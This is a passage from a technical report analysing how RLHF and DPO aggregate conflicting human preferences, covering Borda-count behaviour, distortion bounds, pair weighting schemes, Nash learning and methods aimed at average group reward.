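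Another advantage of the Borda count is that it reflects some of the strength of preferences, even if each annotator reports only an order. In the three-group population, 65% of people rank a one place above b, while 35% rank b two places above a. Weighting each share by the distance gives 0.70 for b and 0.65 for a, so b comes out ahead. A simple majority vote between the two would ignore the distance.

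This feature also explains how the Borda count relates to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for ranking three or more options meets a short list of fairness conditions. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between a and b may not depend on how people rank anything else. The Stanford chapter notes that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version, in which the choice may also depend on how many options each person places between a and b. But that number is a crude measure of how strongly a person prefers one to the other, and for a language model it depends on which responses the developer happened to sample.

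The Borda count also respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. However, Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and colleagues that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a linear function of a response's features, because the fit then cannot adjust each response's reward separately. The whole Borda result relies on being able to do so, which a network with shared parameters can do only approximately.

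But the rule can favour bland answers and neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, who need that information badly. If 80% of customers are high-income and everyone always labels according to preference, 80% of the labels favour the other content, however great the need of low-income students. If customers gave numerical ratings instead, a model fitted by least squares would converge to the average rating, which does reflect how much low-income students need the information.

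Annotators can also gain from labelling dishonestly under Borda counting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the three-group population, the 25% group ranks c first and b last, and b wins. If its members labelled a as better than c, the Borda count of a would rise from 0.525 to 0.65, and a, their second choice, would win instead. Slightly more than a fifth of the group would be enough to change the winner.

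### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be for users on average. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers a to b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η measures how consistently people choose the response they like better. (The paper calls this parameter β, but this report uses β for the strength of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy, for the population where this ratio is largest.

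Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses splits the labels evenly. Suppose η = 4.6, so a user picks a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 only 1% of the time. Let 2.3% of users have utility 1 for response a and 0 for all others, while everyone else has utility 0 for a and 0.01 for the others. The few strong preferences for a exactly balance the many weak ones against it, so the labels don't distinguish a from the other responses. Yet a has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.010 for any other response, a ratio of 2.34.

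Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner, which RLHF and DPO approach as the KL penalty vanishes, has a distortion of at most D². They also prove that for large η this distortion can reach about η, twice the unavoidable level. Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of exactly D. Without fitting a reward, it looks for a policy whose responses are preferred to those of any other allowed policy at least half the time on average.

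| η | Chance of picking utility 0 over utility 1 | Unavoidable distortion, D | Upper bound for Borda, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Distortion grows as people choose more consistently. An annotator who nearly always picks the better response gives the same label whether the difference is small or large. A noisy annotator makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the frequency of mistakes indicates its size. The Borda count is therefore a decent substitute for average utility when annotators are noisy.

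These are worst cases, and a large ratio can correspond to a small absolute loss. In the population above, choosing the wrong response loses 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses look much milder on real ratings. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison for each person in the training set, and measured the outcome on held-out ratings. The simulated labels always followed the ratings, so η was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. Nash learning still came within a factor of 1.28 of the best fixed policy for whichever of six overlapping groups fared worst.

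But serving all four coffees equally often gave a better figure for the worst-off group, 1.12. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several subgroups. The experiment did not include DPO or any other Borda method, so the size of the gap between Borda and Nash learning on real ratings is still unknown.

The theoretical gap widens when the policy has to stay close to its reference. Nash learning keeps the same bound D, measured against the best policy within the same KL distance. For RLHF and DPO, Gölz and colleagues construct cases with three responses, a, b and c, where the distortion grows exponentially in η. Most users like c best and get a small utility of 1/η from a and none from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. The annotators almost always compare a or b with c, and both usually lose. Because of the minority, b loses slightly less often and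 so scores higher than a. The reference policy almost never produces c, so the choice is between a and b, and training picks b.

At η = 4.6 the damage is still moderate. With a minority of 3.5%, the average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.035 for b, a ratio of 6. The construction also requires annotators to see c far more often than the reference policy would produce it. In the more natural case where the compared responses come from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues show only that the distortion can reach about η, and they leave an upper bound as an open question.

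## Weights on pairs of responses

The result that pooled training ranks responses by Borda count assumes that every pair of responses has equal weight in the loss. Few datasets satisfy this assumption, and some training methods deliberately weight pairs unequally. The weights don't affect the fitted scores when all labels come from a single shared reward function, but when labels come from several groups, the weights help determine which response scores highest.

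### Two sources of the weight

The weight of a pair is μ(a,b) = f(a,b)·ω(a,b), where f(a,b) is how often the pair occurs among the labels and ω(a,b) is the number the developer multiplies the loss on that pair by. Ordinary DPO sets ω to 1.

The frequency f usually depends on how often a model writes each response, because developers often have a language model write both candidates. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, represent this by drawing the two responses independently from one distribution, so a pair's frequency is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities. If the reference model writes the candidates, f(a,b) is proportional to π_ref(a)·π_ref(b). For example, if the reference model writes a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, the pairs (a,b) and (a,c) each occur twice as often as (b,c).

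The explicit factor ω lets a developer discount pairs that seem uninformative, or emphasize pairs that the current policy might itself produce.

### Soft Preference Optimization

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a loss that contains such a factor. The method, SPO, predicts the winner of a comparison from the policy's own probabilities, without dividing by the reference:

q(a,b) = π(a)^α / (π(a)^α + π(b)^α).

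At α = 1 this is the probability that the policy answers a, given that it answers either a or b. The preference loss is

−(1/α)·E[ω(a_w,a_l)·log q(a_w,a_l)],

and SPO adds a separate KL penalty, which it estimates on fresh samples from the model. The penalty therefore restrains the policy on all its outputs, whereas DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the labelled responses. Without the penalty, SPO's loss equals the DPO loss with a uniform reference and β = α, apart from the constant 1/α and the weight.

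Each label moves the parameters in the direction

ω(a_w,a_l)·q(a_l,a_w)·(∇log π(a_w) − ∇log π(a_l)).

As in DPO, a surprising label has more effect, here through the term q(a_l,a_w). The weight ω then scales the whole step.

For ω, the paper suggests 2σ((π(a) + π(b))^γ − M), where M is the average of (π(a) + π(b))^γ over the training batch. This gives less weight to pairs of improbable responses, which are presumably poor ones. The experiments used γ = 0.01, which makes the weights fairly even and keeps them between 0.54 and 1.46. Whole texts have tiny probabilities, so π(a) + π(b) might be e^(−100) for one pair and e^(−200) for another. Raising these to the power 0.01 gives 0.37 and 0.14, and if M lay halfway between them, the weights would be 1.06 and 0.94.

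SPO computes ω from the current policy, then treats it as a constant when differentiating the loss (a stopped gradient). If the gradient also passed through ω, the model could reduce its loss on a badly predicted pair by making both responses less probable, without predicting the pair any better.

The measured gain from the weights is small. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-4 and compared its answers with those of the model before preference training. It won 61.6% of comparisons when trained with weights, 60.8% without them, and 59.2% with DPO. After correcting for answer length, the figures were 56.3%, 53.2% and 51.3%. In tests on children's stories, weights raised the win rate from 67.8% to 70.5% when the labels identified the best of four, but didn't help when the labels gave full rankings. The standard error in the story tests was up to 1.5 points. Each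 test took its labels from one language model (GPT-4o for the stories), so none involved groups with different tastes.

The paper proves that the weights do not change the final policy if one reward function r generated the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, every pair occurs in the data, and the model can set each response's probability freely. Under these assumptions, training on the preference loss with any positive, symmetric weight (ω(a,b) = ω(b,a)) converges to a policy proportional to exp(r(a)/α). This holds from any starting point, even if the weights change as the policy changes. The proof shows that the distance to this policy keeps shrinking.

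Symmetry matters because a weight that depends on which response won changes the preference rate that the loss fits. If labels favoring a counted double, an even split between a and b would be fitted as a two-thirds majority for a.

### Why the theorem needs one reward function

The SPO paper presents the method as one that does not need an underlying reward, and says the experts who label the data may be "a group of humans with slightly differing preferences". But the theorem doesn't cover such a group, because its proof replaces the preference probabilities with those of a single reward function.

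To see what goes wrong, give each response a free parameter θ(a), with π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)). The average push on θ(a) has the same form as for the pooled DPO loss, except that each pair now carries its weight:

Σ_b μ(a,b)·[P(a≻b) − q(a,b)].

If one reward function generated the labels, the policy proportional to exp(r(a)/α) makes every bracket zero, whatever the weights are. With a mixture of groups, there may be no policy that makes every bracket zero. The pushes then sum to zero only when positive and negative errors cancel, and the weights determine which policy achieves this.

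With three responses the cancellation has a simple form. Write e(a,b) = P(a≻b) − q(a,b) for the prediction error on a pair. The push on a is zero when μ(a,b)·e(a,b) = μ(c,a)·e(c,a), and the other two responses give matching equations. At rest, therefore,

μ(a,b)·e(a,b) = μ(b,c)·e(b,c) = μ(c,a)·e(c,a).

The weighted errors are equal on every pair in the cycle, so a pair with twice the weight of another has half its error. In the three-group population, where majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, equal weights gave an error of 17 points on every pair. Unequal weights shift error from the heavier pairs to the lighter ones, which changes the policy.

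The theorem can also fail with a single reward function, if the model cannot represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. For one set of pair counts, DPO learned a policy that gave the best response only 21% of the time, less often than either of the others. When each pair occurred ten times, the policy gave the best response 48% of the time. A language model shares its parameters across many prompts and responses, so the same problem presumably affects real training, even where annotators agree.

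### Three kinds of weight on one population

The papers above do not work out how the weights affect a mixture of groups, so the figures below are original calculations. They apply the average push to the three-group population, where 40% rank a≻b≻c, 35% rank b≻c≻a and 25% rank c≻a≻b. They assume unlimited labels, annotators who always follow their group's ranking, pairs sampled equally often and no separate KL penalty.

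When every pair has the same weight μ, the equations are those of the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Their solution, from the previous section, gives a policy of 35% a, 38% b and 27% c at α = 1.

**Weights π(a) + π(b).** This is the simplest version of SPO's weight, without the exponent γ and the batch average. At α = 1 the denominator of q(a,b) is also π(a) + π(b), so it cancels, and each pair contributes

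(π(a) + π(b))·P(a≻b) − π(a) = π(b)·P(a≻b) − π(a)·P(b≻a).

Setting the sum over b to zero gives

π(a)·Σ_b P(b≻a) = Σ_b π(b)·P(a≻b).

This equation describes the long-run behaviour of a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. At each step, the chain draws one of the other responses at random and switches to it with the probability that an annotator prefers it to the current one. The left side of the equation is the rate at which the chain leaves a, and the right side is the rate at which it arrives at a. The probabilities that make these rates equal for every response are the chain's stationary distribution.

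For the three-group population, balance at a requires 0.95·π(a) = 0.65·π(b) + 0.40·π(c), and balance at b requires 0.90·π(b) = 0.35·π(a) + 0.75·π(c). The solution is 36.4% a, 36.6% b and 27.0% c. If the steps are small, training with these weights converges to this stationary distribution from any starting point, because the KL divergence of the stationary distribution from the policy keeps falling.

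**Weights π(a)·π(b).** This is the probability that the policy would produce both responses if it answered twice. Take α = 0, for which every q is one half. The push on θ(a) becomes

π(a)·Σ_b π(b)·[P(a≻b) − ½].

If π(a) is positive, the push is zero only when a wins half of its comparisons against responses drawn from the policy. A policy is a maximal lottery if this holds for every response with positive probability and no other response beats the policy on average. The majority margins in the three-group population are 15 points for a over b, 25 for b over c and 10 for c over a. For a, the gain against b must equal the loss against c, so 15·π(b) = 10·π(c). For b, 15·π(a) = 25·π(c). The maximal lottery is therefore 50% a, 20% b and 30% c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so b has the lowest probability because the margin for c over a is the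 smallest.

With equal weights at the same α = 0, θ(b) would increase at a constant rate forever, and the policy would answer b every time.

### How much the weight matters at a realistic setting

The comparison so far changes both the weights and α. To separate their effects, the table gives solutions to the same equations for each weight at two values of α. Each cell gives the percentages for a, b and c.

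| Pair weight | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 / 38 / 27 | 33 / 65 / 2 |
| π(a) + π(b) | 36 / 37 / 27 | 59 / 22 / 19 |
| π(a)·π(b) | 37 / 35 / 27 | 51 / 23 / 26 |

At α = 1 the policy stays close to uniform and the weights hardly matter. At α = 0.1, which corresponds to the default β in the original DPO experiments, the weights determine which response is most probable. Equal weights give b most of the probability, whereas both policy-dependent weights favour a. Response c, which a quarter of the population ranks first, gets 2% with equal weights and about 20 to 25% with the others. Policy-dependent weights keep c's probability higher because, as the policy concentrates on a few responses, the comparisons among those responses dominate the loss. Majority preferences in this population form a cycle, so any response that comes to dominate the policy is beaten by another.

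That protection depends on the cycle. If one response won a majority against every other response, the weights π(a)·π(b) with α = 0 would lead the policy to put all its probability on that response, even if a 40% minority preferred another.

### Circling around the maximal lottery

The 50/20/30 policy is a rest point, but training doesn't reach it unless something damps the cycling. When the policy puts extra probability on b, training shifts it towards a, which beats b. Extra probability on a then shifts it towards c, and extra probability on c shifts it back towards b.

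At α = 0, training with very small steps moves the policy around a closed loop. If p is the 50/20/30 policy, the quantity Σ_a p(a)·exp(−θ(a)) stays constant, so the policy can neither converge to p nor drift steadily away from it. Starting from a uniform policy, the share of a swings between about 31% and 70%. With steps of ordinary size, the quantity grows at each step and the loops widen. In either case, the final policy would depend on when the developer stopped training.

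Ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss cannot loop like this, because the loss would have to keep falling and still return to its starting value. With the stopped gradient, the loop is possible because the loss being minimized changes from one step to the next.

One standard remedy is to average the policies along the path, which recovers 50/20/30 if the average has suitable weights. The other is to add a small KL penalty towards a uniform reference, which makes the path spiral inward to a point near the lottery. A positive α has the same effect, which is why the entries at α = 0.1 in the table are stable.

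### Markov chains and Nash learning

Two existing methods are designed to produce policies of these kinds directly. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) propose one of them, Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF). The chain moves from response a to response b with probability proportional to π_ref(b)·exp(U(a,b)), where U(a,b) is large when people prefer b to a. The aligned policy is the chain's stationary distribution. The idea comes from older methods that rank items by a random walk over their comparisons.

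The MCHF chain differs from the one that the weights π(a) + π(b) produce. At each step, MCHF chooses among all candidates at once and takes the reference model's probabilities into account, while the other chain considers one challenger drawn uniformly at random. If U is the log-odds of the pooled preference and the reference is uniform, MCHF gives the three-group population 37% a, 35% b and 28% c, while the other chain gives 36%, 37% and 27%. The two chains agree exactly when a single Bradley-Terry model fits and the reference is uniform.

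Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and it corresponds to the pair weights π(a)·π(b). Without KL terms, its solution is the maximal lottery. Koriyama and Liang write the method as a game between two policies, each with a KL term that keeps it near the reference policy.

The connection with DPO becomes visible through IPO, for which Chen and colleagues give the exact solution. If the compared responses come from a fixed distribution m, the IPO policy is

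π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(B(a)/β), where B(a) = Σ_b m(b)·P(a≻b).

B(a) is the Borda count against opponents from m. Now take the DPO loss with weights π(a)·π(b). When the scores are small, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, and setting the pushes to zero gives approximately

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp((4/β)·Σ_b π(b)·P(a≻b)).

The formula has the same form, but the opponents now come from the policy itself. This formula is also the solution of Nash learning when the payoff is the preference probability and the KL strength is β/4. In the three-group population with β = 0.1, it gives 51/23/26, matching the table. So a developer can move DPO from Borda counting almost all the way to Nash learning by changing only the pair weights.

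Koriyama and Liang prove a related result for preferences that are close to those of a single reward. The first step of both MCHF and an iterative form of Nash learning then approximately reproduces RLHF, with a reward equal to a response's average advantage over the reference model's responses. The second step adds the main correction for cyclic preferences, and later steps change little. When groups conflict only mildly, two rounds may therefore give most of the benefit of the more complicated methods. The guarantee doesn't extend to strong cycles.

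*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats DPO as choosing a winner from a tournament between outputs, and lists maximal lotteries among the voting-theory solutions that researchers could bring into DPO. Pair weights are one way to do this.

### Weighting pairs by the current policy

*WPO* (2024), short for weighted preference optimization, already uses weights close to π(a)·π(b). The paper observes that DPO treats all pairs alike, whether or not the current policy might produce them. To imitate training on the policy's own samples, WPO multiplies each pair's loss by the pair's probability under the current policy. Because long texts have minute probabilities, the implementation normalizes probabilities for length. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes WPO as the DPO loss times a stop-gradient weight, and notes that it keeps DPO's objective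 of widening the margin between winner and loser.

On a mixture of groups, that unchanged objective can still lead to a different policy, as the 65% and 23% for response b in the table show. Length normalization makes the weights more even, so the result for WPO itself is probably between the two rows.

There is also a dispute about whether WPO correctly imitates samples from the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the proper weight is the ratio of the pair's probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that generated the data. The reason follows from μ = f·ω. If the reference model generated the pairs, f is already π_ref(a)·π_ref(b), so weighting by π(a)·π(b) alone leaves this factor in μ. Dividing the weight by the same factor removes it. The two methods agree only if the generating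 model is uniform, although WPO's simpler weight may be a sensible choice when that model is unavailable.

The error can be large for a mixture. Suppose again that the reference model writes a 50% of the time and b and c 25% of the time each, and take α = 0. With the correct ratio, the rest point is 50% a, 20% b and 30% c. The uncorrected weight divides each response's probability by its reference probability, which gives 33%, 27% and 40% after rescaling. The policy would then write c, the first choice of a quarter of the population, most often, purely because the reference model wrote it less often than a.

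### Changing how often pairs occur

Sampling can also reverse the result without any explicit weight. Suppose ordinary DPO is trained on the three-group population and annotators see the pair (b,c) half as often as the other two pairs. The error on (b,c) must then be twice the error on each of the others. Errors of 12.5 points on (a,b) and (c,a) and 25 points on (b,c) satisfy this, with predicted probabilities of 0.525 for a over b, 0.50 for b over c and 0.475 for c over a. A single set of scores produces these probabilities, with b and c equal and a 0.10 higher.

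| Pairs (b,c) in the data | π(a) at β = 0.1 | π(b) | π(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the others | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Half as often | 58% | 21% | 21% |

Response b wins 75% of its comparisons with c, so it loses its best source of wins when those pairs become rare. Cutting the b–c pairs by one quarter is enough to bring response a level with b. Both datasets record the same opinions from the same people, and more labels would not remove the difference.

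A reference model that writes response a half the time, and b and c a quarter of the time each, produces exactly this halving. It favours a in two ways, because the policy starts from the reference and the pairs are sampled from it. At β = 0.1, the trained policy answers a 73% of the time. If the developer had used the same reference but sampled every pair equally often, the policy would answer a 50% of the time and b 49%.

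Paraphrases have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often produces many versions of one answer, and that each version counts as a separate opponent for the other responses. If annotators also judge a paraphrase of a as a fourth response, a's content is compared with b and c twice as often, which again amounts to halving the weight of (b,c). Here that would be enough to move b from first place to joint last, although the number of paraphrases is not evidence of what people prefer. Halpern and colleagues discuss robustness to such near-copies as a requirement for reward learning.

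### Which orderings survive a change in sampling

Chen and colleagues prove results about when a change in sampling can reorder the responses under IPO. A Condorcet winner is a response that wins a majority vote against each other response. No single sampling distribution makes IPO give the Condorcet winner the highest probability for all possible preferences. But whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some distribution chosen for those preferences does, and one that favours the better-liked responses can be enough.

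The noisier version of the three-group population illustrates both results. When each annotator's reward drops by 1 from the first choice to the second and by 1 again to the third, a beats b in 52% of labels and c in 51%, so a is the Condorcet winner. Under equal sampling, b has the highest Borda count because it beats c in 58% of labels. Response a has the highest count once c makes up less than about a fifth of the sampled responses. A developer would already have to know the preferences to choose that distribution, and the paper leaves this problem to future work.

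The order of the responses stays the same under any sampling if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever a ranks above b and b above c, the majority for a over c is at least as large as those for a over b and for b over c. A single Bradley-Terry model always has this property. A mixture may have it, but the noisy population does not, because 51% is less than 58%. Sampling can still change the size of the gaps between responses when the order stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the preferences, sampling highly ranked responses more often widens the gaps between them and makes the policy less varied. A minority's favourite that ranks second can therefore lose probability while still ranking second.

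### Sensitivity in survey data

Shirali and colleagues constructed an example in which a small change in how often one response is sampled changes which response DPO ranks highest. One group assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group assigns them 3, 9 and 4. Annotators see the first two responses equally often and the third rarely. DPO ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%. Labels comparing the first two responses split almost evenly, 49.8% to 50.2%, so their results against the third decide the order. The average rewards, 4.5 for the first response and 5 for the second, don't depend on sampling.

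To find out whether rankings of ordinary opinions also depend on how the options are sampled, they examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They estimated rewards in the same way as for the electric-vehicle question and computed the Borda ranking under different sampling distributions. In 306 questions (20%), at least one distribution that still included every option changed the ranking. In 136 questions (9%), at least one such distribution changed the top answer.

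They also measured how far the sampling had to move from uniform, using total variation distance, the probability that must shift from some options to others. In half of the changeable cases, a distance below 0.23 was enough. With four options, that is roughly a move from 25% each to 48% for one option and about 17% for each of the others. Language models often sample their own answers less evenly than this, so shifts of this size could easily occur. For electric vehicles, a distance of 0.2 changed which option came first.

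These figures show what sampling could do, because the researchers searched for the smallest shift that would change each ranking. A shift of the same size in another direction might change nothing, and in four out of five questions no sampling distribution changed the order. But the surveys offer only a few fixed options, while a chatbot has an almost unlimited number of possible answers, many of them nearly tied, so the order of its answers is probably more sensitive to sampling.

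Repeated training can amplify an initial imbalance. Chen and colleagues study a loop in which each round's policy helps generate the next round's pairs and may also become the next reference. If updates are aggressive and most pairs come from the current policy, the policy can oscillate forever when preferences are cyclic, as with the weights π(a)·π(b) at α = 0, or collapse onto a single response when preferences are strongly transitive. They prove that the loop converges for certain settings of the update strength, the share of pairs from the current policy and the rate at which the reference changes.

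## Aiming at the average reward of all groups

DPO on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, and that ranking can change with the pairs the developer happened to collect. Nobody picked this rule as a goal; it is a by-product of the loss. A developer could instead start from a goal and then ask which labels and which loss lead to it. The simplest goal is the average reward,

r̄(a) = Σ_g w_g·r_g(a),

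where w_g is group g's share of the users whom the policy will serve, which may differ from its share of the labels.

The average reward follows from counting every user equally. Suppose each group judges a policy by the usual KL-regularized objective with its own reward function. Averaging over the groups leaves the KL term as it is and replaces r_g with r̄. The best single policy is therefore

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(r̄(a)/β).

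Shirali and colleagues try to learn this policy. Gölz and colleagues call satisfying users on average "a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment", which means training a model to serve people with different values.

An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how this goal differs from the Borda count. Two responses have rewards of 0.5 and 1 for 90% of the population. The other 10% find the second response offensive, and their rewards are 0.5 and −10. The second response is preferred in 56% of the pooled labels, so DPO favours it. Its average reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for the first, so π* favours the first. The two rankings agreed on most of the paper's Pew survey questions, however, possibly because the political groups gave similar answers. The choice of goal matters mainly when groups disagree and at least one of them has strong preferences.

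### Why the goal has to be a weighted sum

A developer might prefer to combine the groups' rewards differently, for example by maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues argue in their Proposition 3.1 that the problem is well defined only if the combination is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

The argument starts from the fact that comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to a constant. Suppose one group assigns rewards of 0 to a and 2 to b, and another assigns 4 to a and 1 to b. The lower of the two rewards is 0 for a and 1 for b, so the worst-off rule picks b. Adding 4 to both of the first group's rewards would change no labels, but the lower reward would become 4 for a and stay 1 for b, so the rule would pick a. Even unlimited labels therefore could not settle which answer is right under this rule. The average reward of a exceeds that of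 b by 0.5 in both cases.

The general proof is short. Let f be a rule that turns the vector r of the groups' rewards for one response into a single reward. Adding a vector of constants c, one for each group, must not change the gap between two responses, so f(r + c) − f(r′ + c) must be the same for every c. Setting c = −r′ gives

f(r) − f(r′) = f(r − r′) − f(0).

The function g(t) = f(t) − f(0) therefore satisfies g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). If f is continuous or monotone, g must be linear, so f is a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant.

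As stated, the proposition requires only that f keep the responses in the same order, and this weaker condition also allows rules such as the exponential of a weighted sum. But the proof uses the gaps between rewards, and a KL-regularized policy depends on those gaps, so the conclusion holds here.

The result has three other conditions. The responses must be varied enough for the rewards to take any value in some interval. The rewards of different groups must share a scale, which is the most doubtful assumption. The function f must depend only on the rewards for the response being scored. The proposition therefore does not cover the Borda count, which also uses the rewards of the other responses. It also does not cover a rule that first measures each group's gain over the reference policy, because subtracting the reference cancels the constant, and max-min goals are possible again in that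 form.

The proposition doesn't determine the group weights either. Weighting each group by its share of users treats every user equally, but any other weights would give an equally well-defined problem.

### Why anonymous labels are not enough

The table compares two populations in which 70% of annotators prefer response a and 30% prefer b. The populations differ only in how strongly each group prefers its response.

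| | Mild minority | Intense minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's reward difference in favour of a | 1.0 | 1.29 |
| Minority's reward difference in favour of b | 1.92 | 5.61 |
| Share of pooled labels for a | 55% | 55% |
| Average reward of a minus that of b | +0.12 | −0.78 |
| Probability of a under π*, β = 0.1 | 78% | 0.04% |
| Probability of a under DPO, β = 0.1 | 88% | 88% |

The last two rows assume a uniform reference policy. Both populations produce the same labels, so every method that uses only anonymous labels must return the same policy for both, and that policy will be badly wrong for at least one of them. Knowing that the shares are 70% and 30% doesn't help, because the label frequency gives one equation for two unknown reward differences.

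Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any continuous preference model with at least two responses and two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved it for two responses and annotators who always label according to their preference. One of the new proofs takes any population, multiplies all its rewards by a large number γ, and adds completely indifferent people until the original members make up a fraction 1/γ of the total. This leaves the average reward unchanged. But if γ is 100, 99% of the labels are coin flips, and as γ grows the labels approach pure noise. An algorithm whose required number of labels depends only on the average reward would therefore have to find the right ranking from noise, and it cannot do better than chance.

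Both constructions rely on a few people with very large reward differences. If nobody's difference exceeded 1, a split of 55% to 45% would put the average difference between 0.12 and 0.28, because σ is almost a straight line between −1 and 1. The developer would then know which response is better on average. So the impossibility is a serious obstacle only where some people feel much more strongly than others, and the developer cannot tell from anonymous labels whether they do.

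Getting further requires more information about who gave each label or a different kind of label. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) finds that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden groups' preferences where binary comparisons can't.

### Two labels from the same person

The least demanding remedy is to record which labels came from the same annotator and nothing else about that person. That is enough to estimate how much annotators differ, and DPO can then account for the differences.

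Let d be the average reward difference between a and b, and let V(a,b) be the variance of that difference across people. DPO treats the pooled preference probability as σ(d). A Taylor expansion around d adds a term for the variance:

P(a≻b) ≈ σ(d) + ½·σ″(d)·V(a,b).

The second derivative σ″ is negative when d is positive and positive when d is negative, so disagreement pulls the pooled probability towards one half. Ordinary DPO mistakes this for a weak shared preference. The first-order corrected DPO of Shirali and colleagues puts the policy's score difference m = s(a) − s(b) in place of d and fits the labels with

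σ(m) + (κ/2)·σ″(m)·V(a,b),

where κ is the strength of the correction. The derivation gives κ = 1, and κ = 0 is ordinary DPO.

To estimate V, the researchers train a joint model J on pairs of labels from the same person. The two labels may concern different prompts. J predicts the probability that the person chooses a given response in both comparisons. Let q be one person's probability of choosing a over b. Querying the model with the pair (a,b) twice gives J₁, the average of q². Querying it once with a as the chosen response and once with b gives J₂, the average of q(1 − q). Their sum is the average of q, which is the pooled probability. Hence J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of q, and dividing by the square of the slope σ′(d) converts it into a variance of reward differences:

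V(a,b) ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(d)².

Training again uses m in place of d. Annotators do not have to judge the same pair twice, but if they do not, the developer relies on J to extrapolate from different pairs to identical ones. The estimate also assumes that a person's errors in the two comparisons are independent.

Anonymous labels do not determine V. In the 70/30 populations, the variance is 1.8 with the mild minority and 10 with the intense one, but the labels are the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, a method that minimizes a sum of losses over individual examples, can estimate V consistently from anonymous labels.

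The correction works well when people differ only moderately. If two equal groups have reward differences of 2 and 0, the average is 1, ordinary DPO fits 0.80, and corrected DPO fits 1.01. The correction does worse on the 70/30 populations, which the paper does not consider. Starting from the reference policy, the corrected loss raises the fitted difference from DPO's 0.20 to 0.29 with the mild minority and to 0.44 with the intense one, although the true averages are 0.12 and −0.78. The variance measures how widely people differ, but not which way the extreme ones lean. Here the extreme people are a minority opposed to the majority, and the correction increases the majority's lead.

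### A label from every group

If a member of every group labels every pair, the developer can learn π* exactly. Suppose there are n equally large groups, and write Δ_g for group g's reward difference r_g(a) − r_g(b). Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that all n labels favour a is the product of σ(Δ_g) over the groups, and the probability that all favour b is the product of σ(−Δ_g). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = exp(z), the odds of a unanimous vote for a against a unanimous vote for b are

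Π_g σ(Δ_g)/σ(−Δ_g) = Π_g exp(Δ_g) = exp(Σ_g Δ_g).

The sum is n times the average reward difference. Among unanimous panels, therefore, a wins with probability σ(n·(r̄(a) − r̄(b))). Shirali and colleagues turn this into a loss that ignores every pair on which the groups disagree and, on the rest, equals

−log σ(n·(s(a_w) − s(a_l))).

With enough data, the loss is minimized when s equals r̄ plus a constant, and the resulting policy is π*. For a single group, the loss is ordinary DPO.

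In the earlier example of summary lengths, DPO slightly favours medium summaries, even though they have the lowest average reward. For medium against long, the three groups' reward differences are −3, 1 and 1, which sum to −1.

| Pair | First response's share of pooled labels | Panels that are unanimous | First response's share of unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium against long | 50.3% | 9.4% | 26.9% |
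| Short against long | 50% | 1.8% | 50% |

Medium wins 26.9% of the unanimous panels, which is σ(−1). Dividing −1 by the number of groups, three, gives −0.33, which is the gap between the average rewards.

Unanimous labels behave like labels from a single annotator with reward Σ_g r_g(a), so pair weights no longer affect the solution if every pair has enough labels.

This method discards the labels from panels that disagree, so collecting one unanimous panel takes about 32 labels on average for medium against long, and about 170 for short against long. For groups of unequal size, a developer could ask people in proportion to the group shares, for example seven from the 70% group and three from the 30% group. The same algebra works, but such a panel would be unanimous only about once in 3,300 attempts with the mild minority and once in 46,000 with the intense one.

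The method also depends on annotators making mistakes. Groups with opposite tastes can agree only when somebody labels against their own taste, and how often this happens shows how strong the preferences are. If the members of the three-group population always followed their rankings, no panel would be unanimous and there would be no data to train on.

### Why the other pairs cannot help

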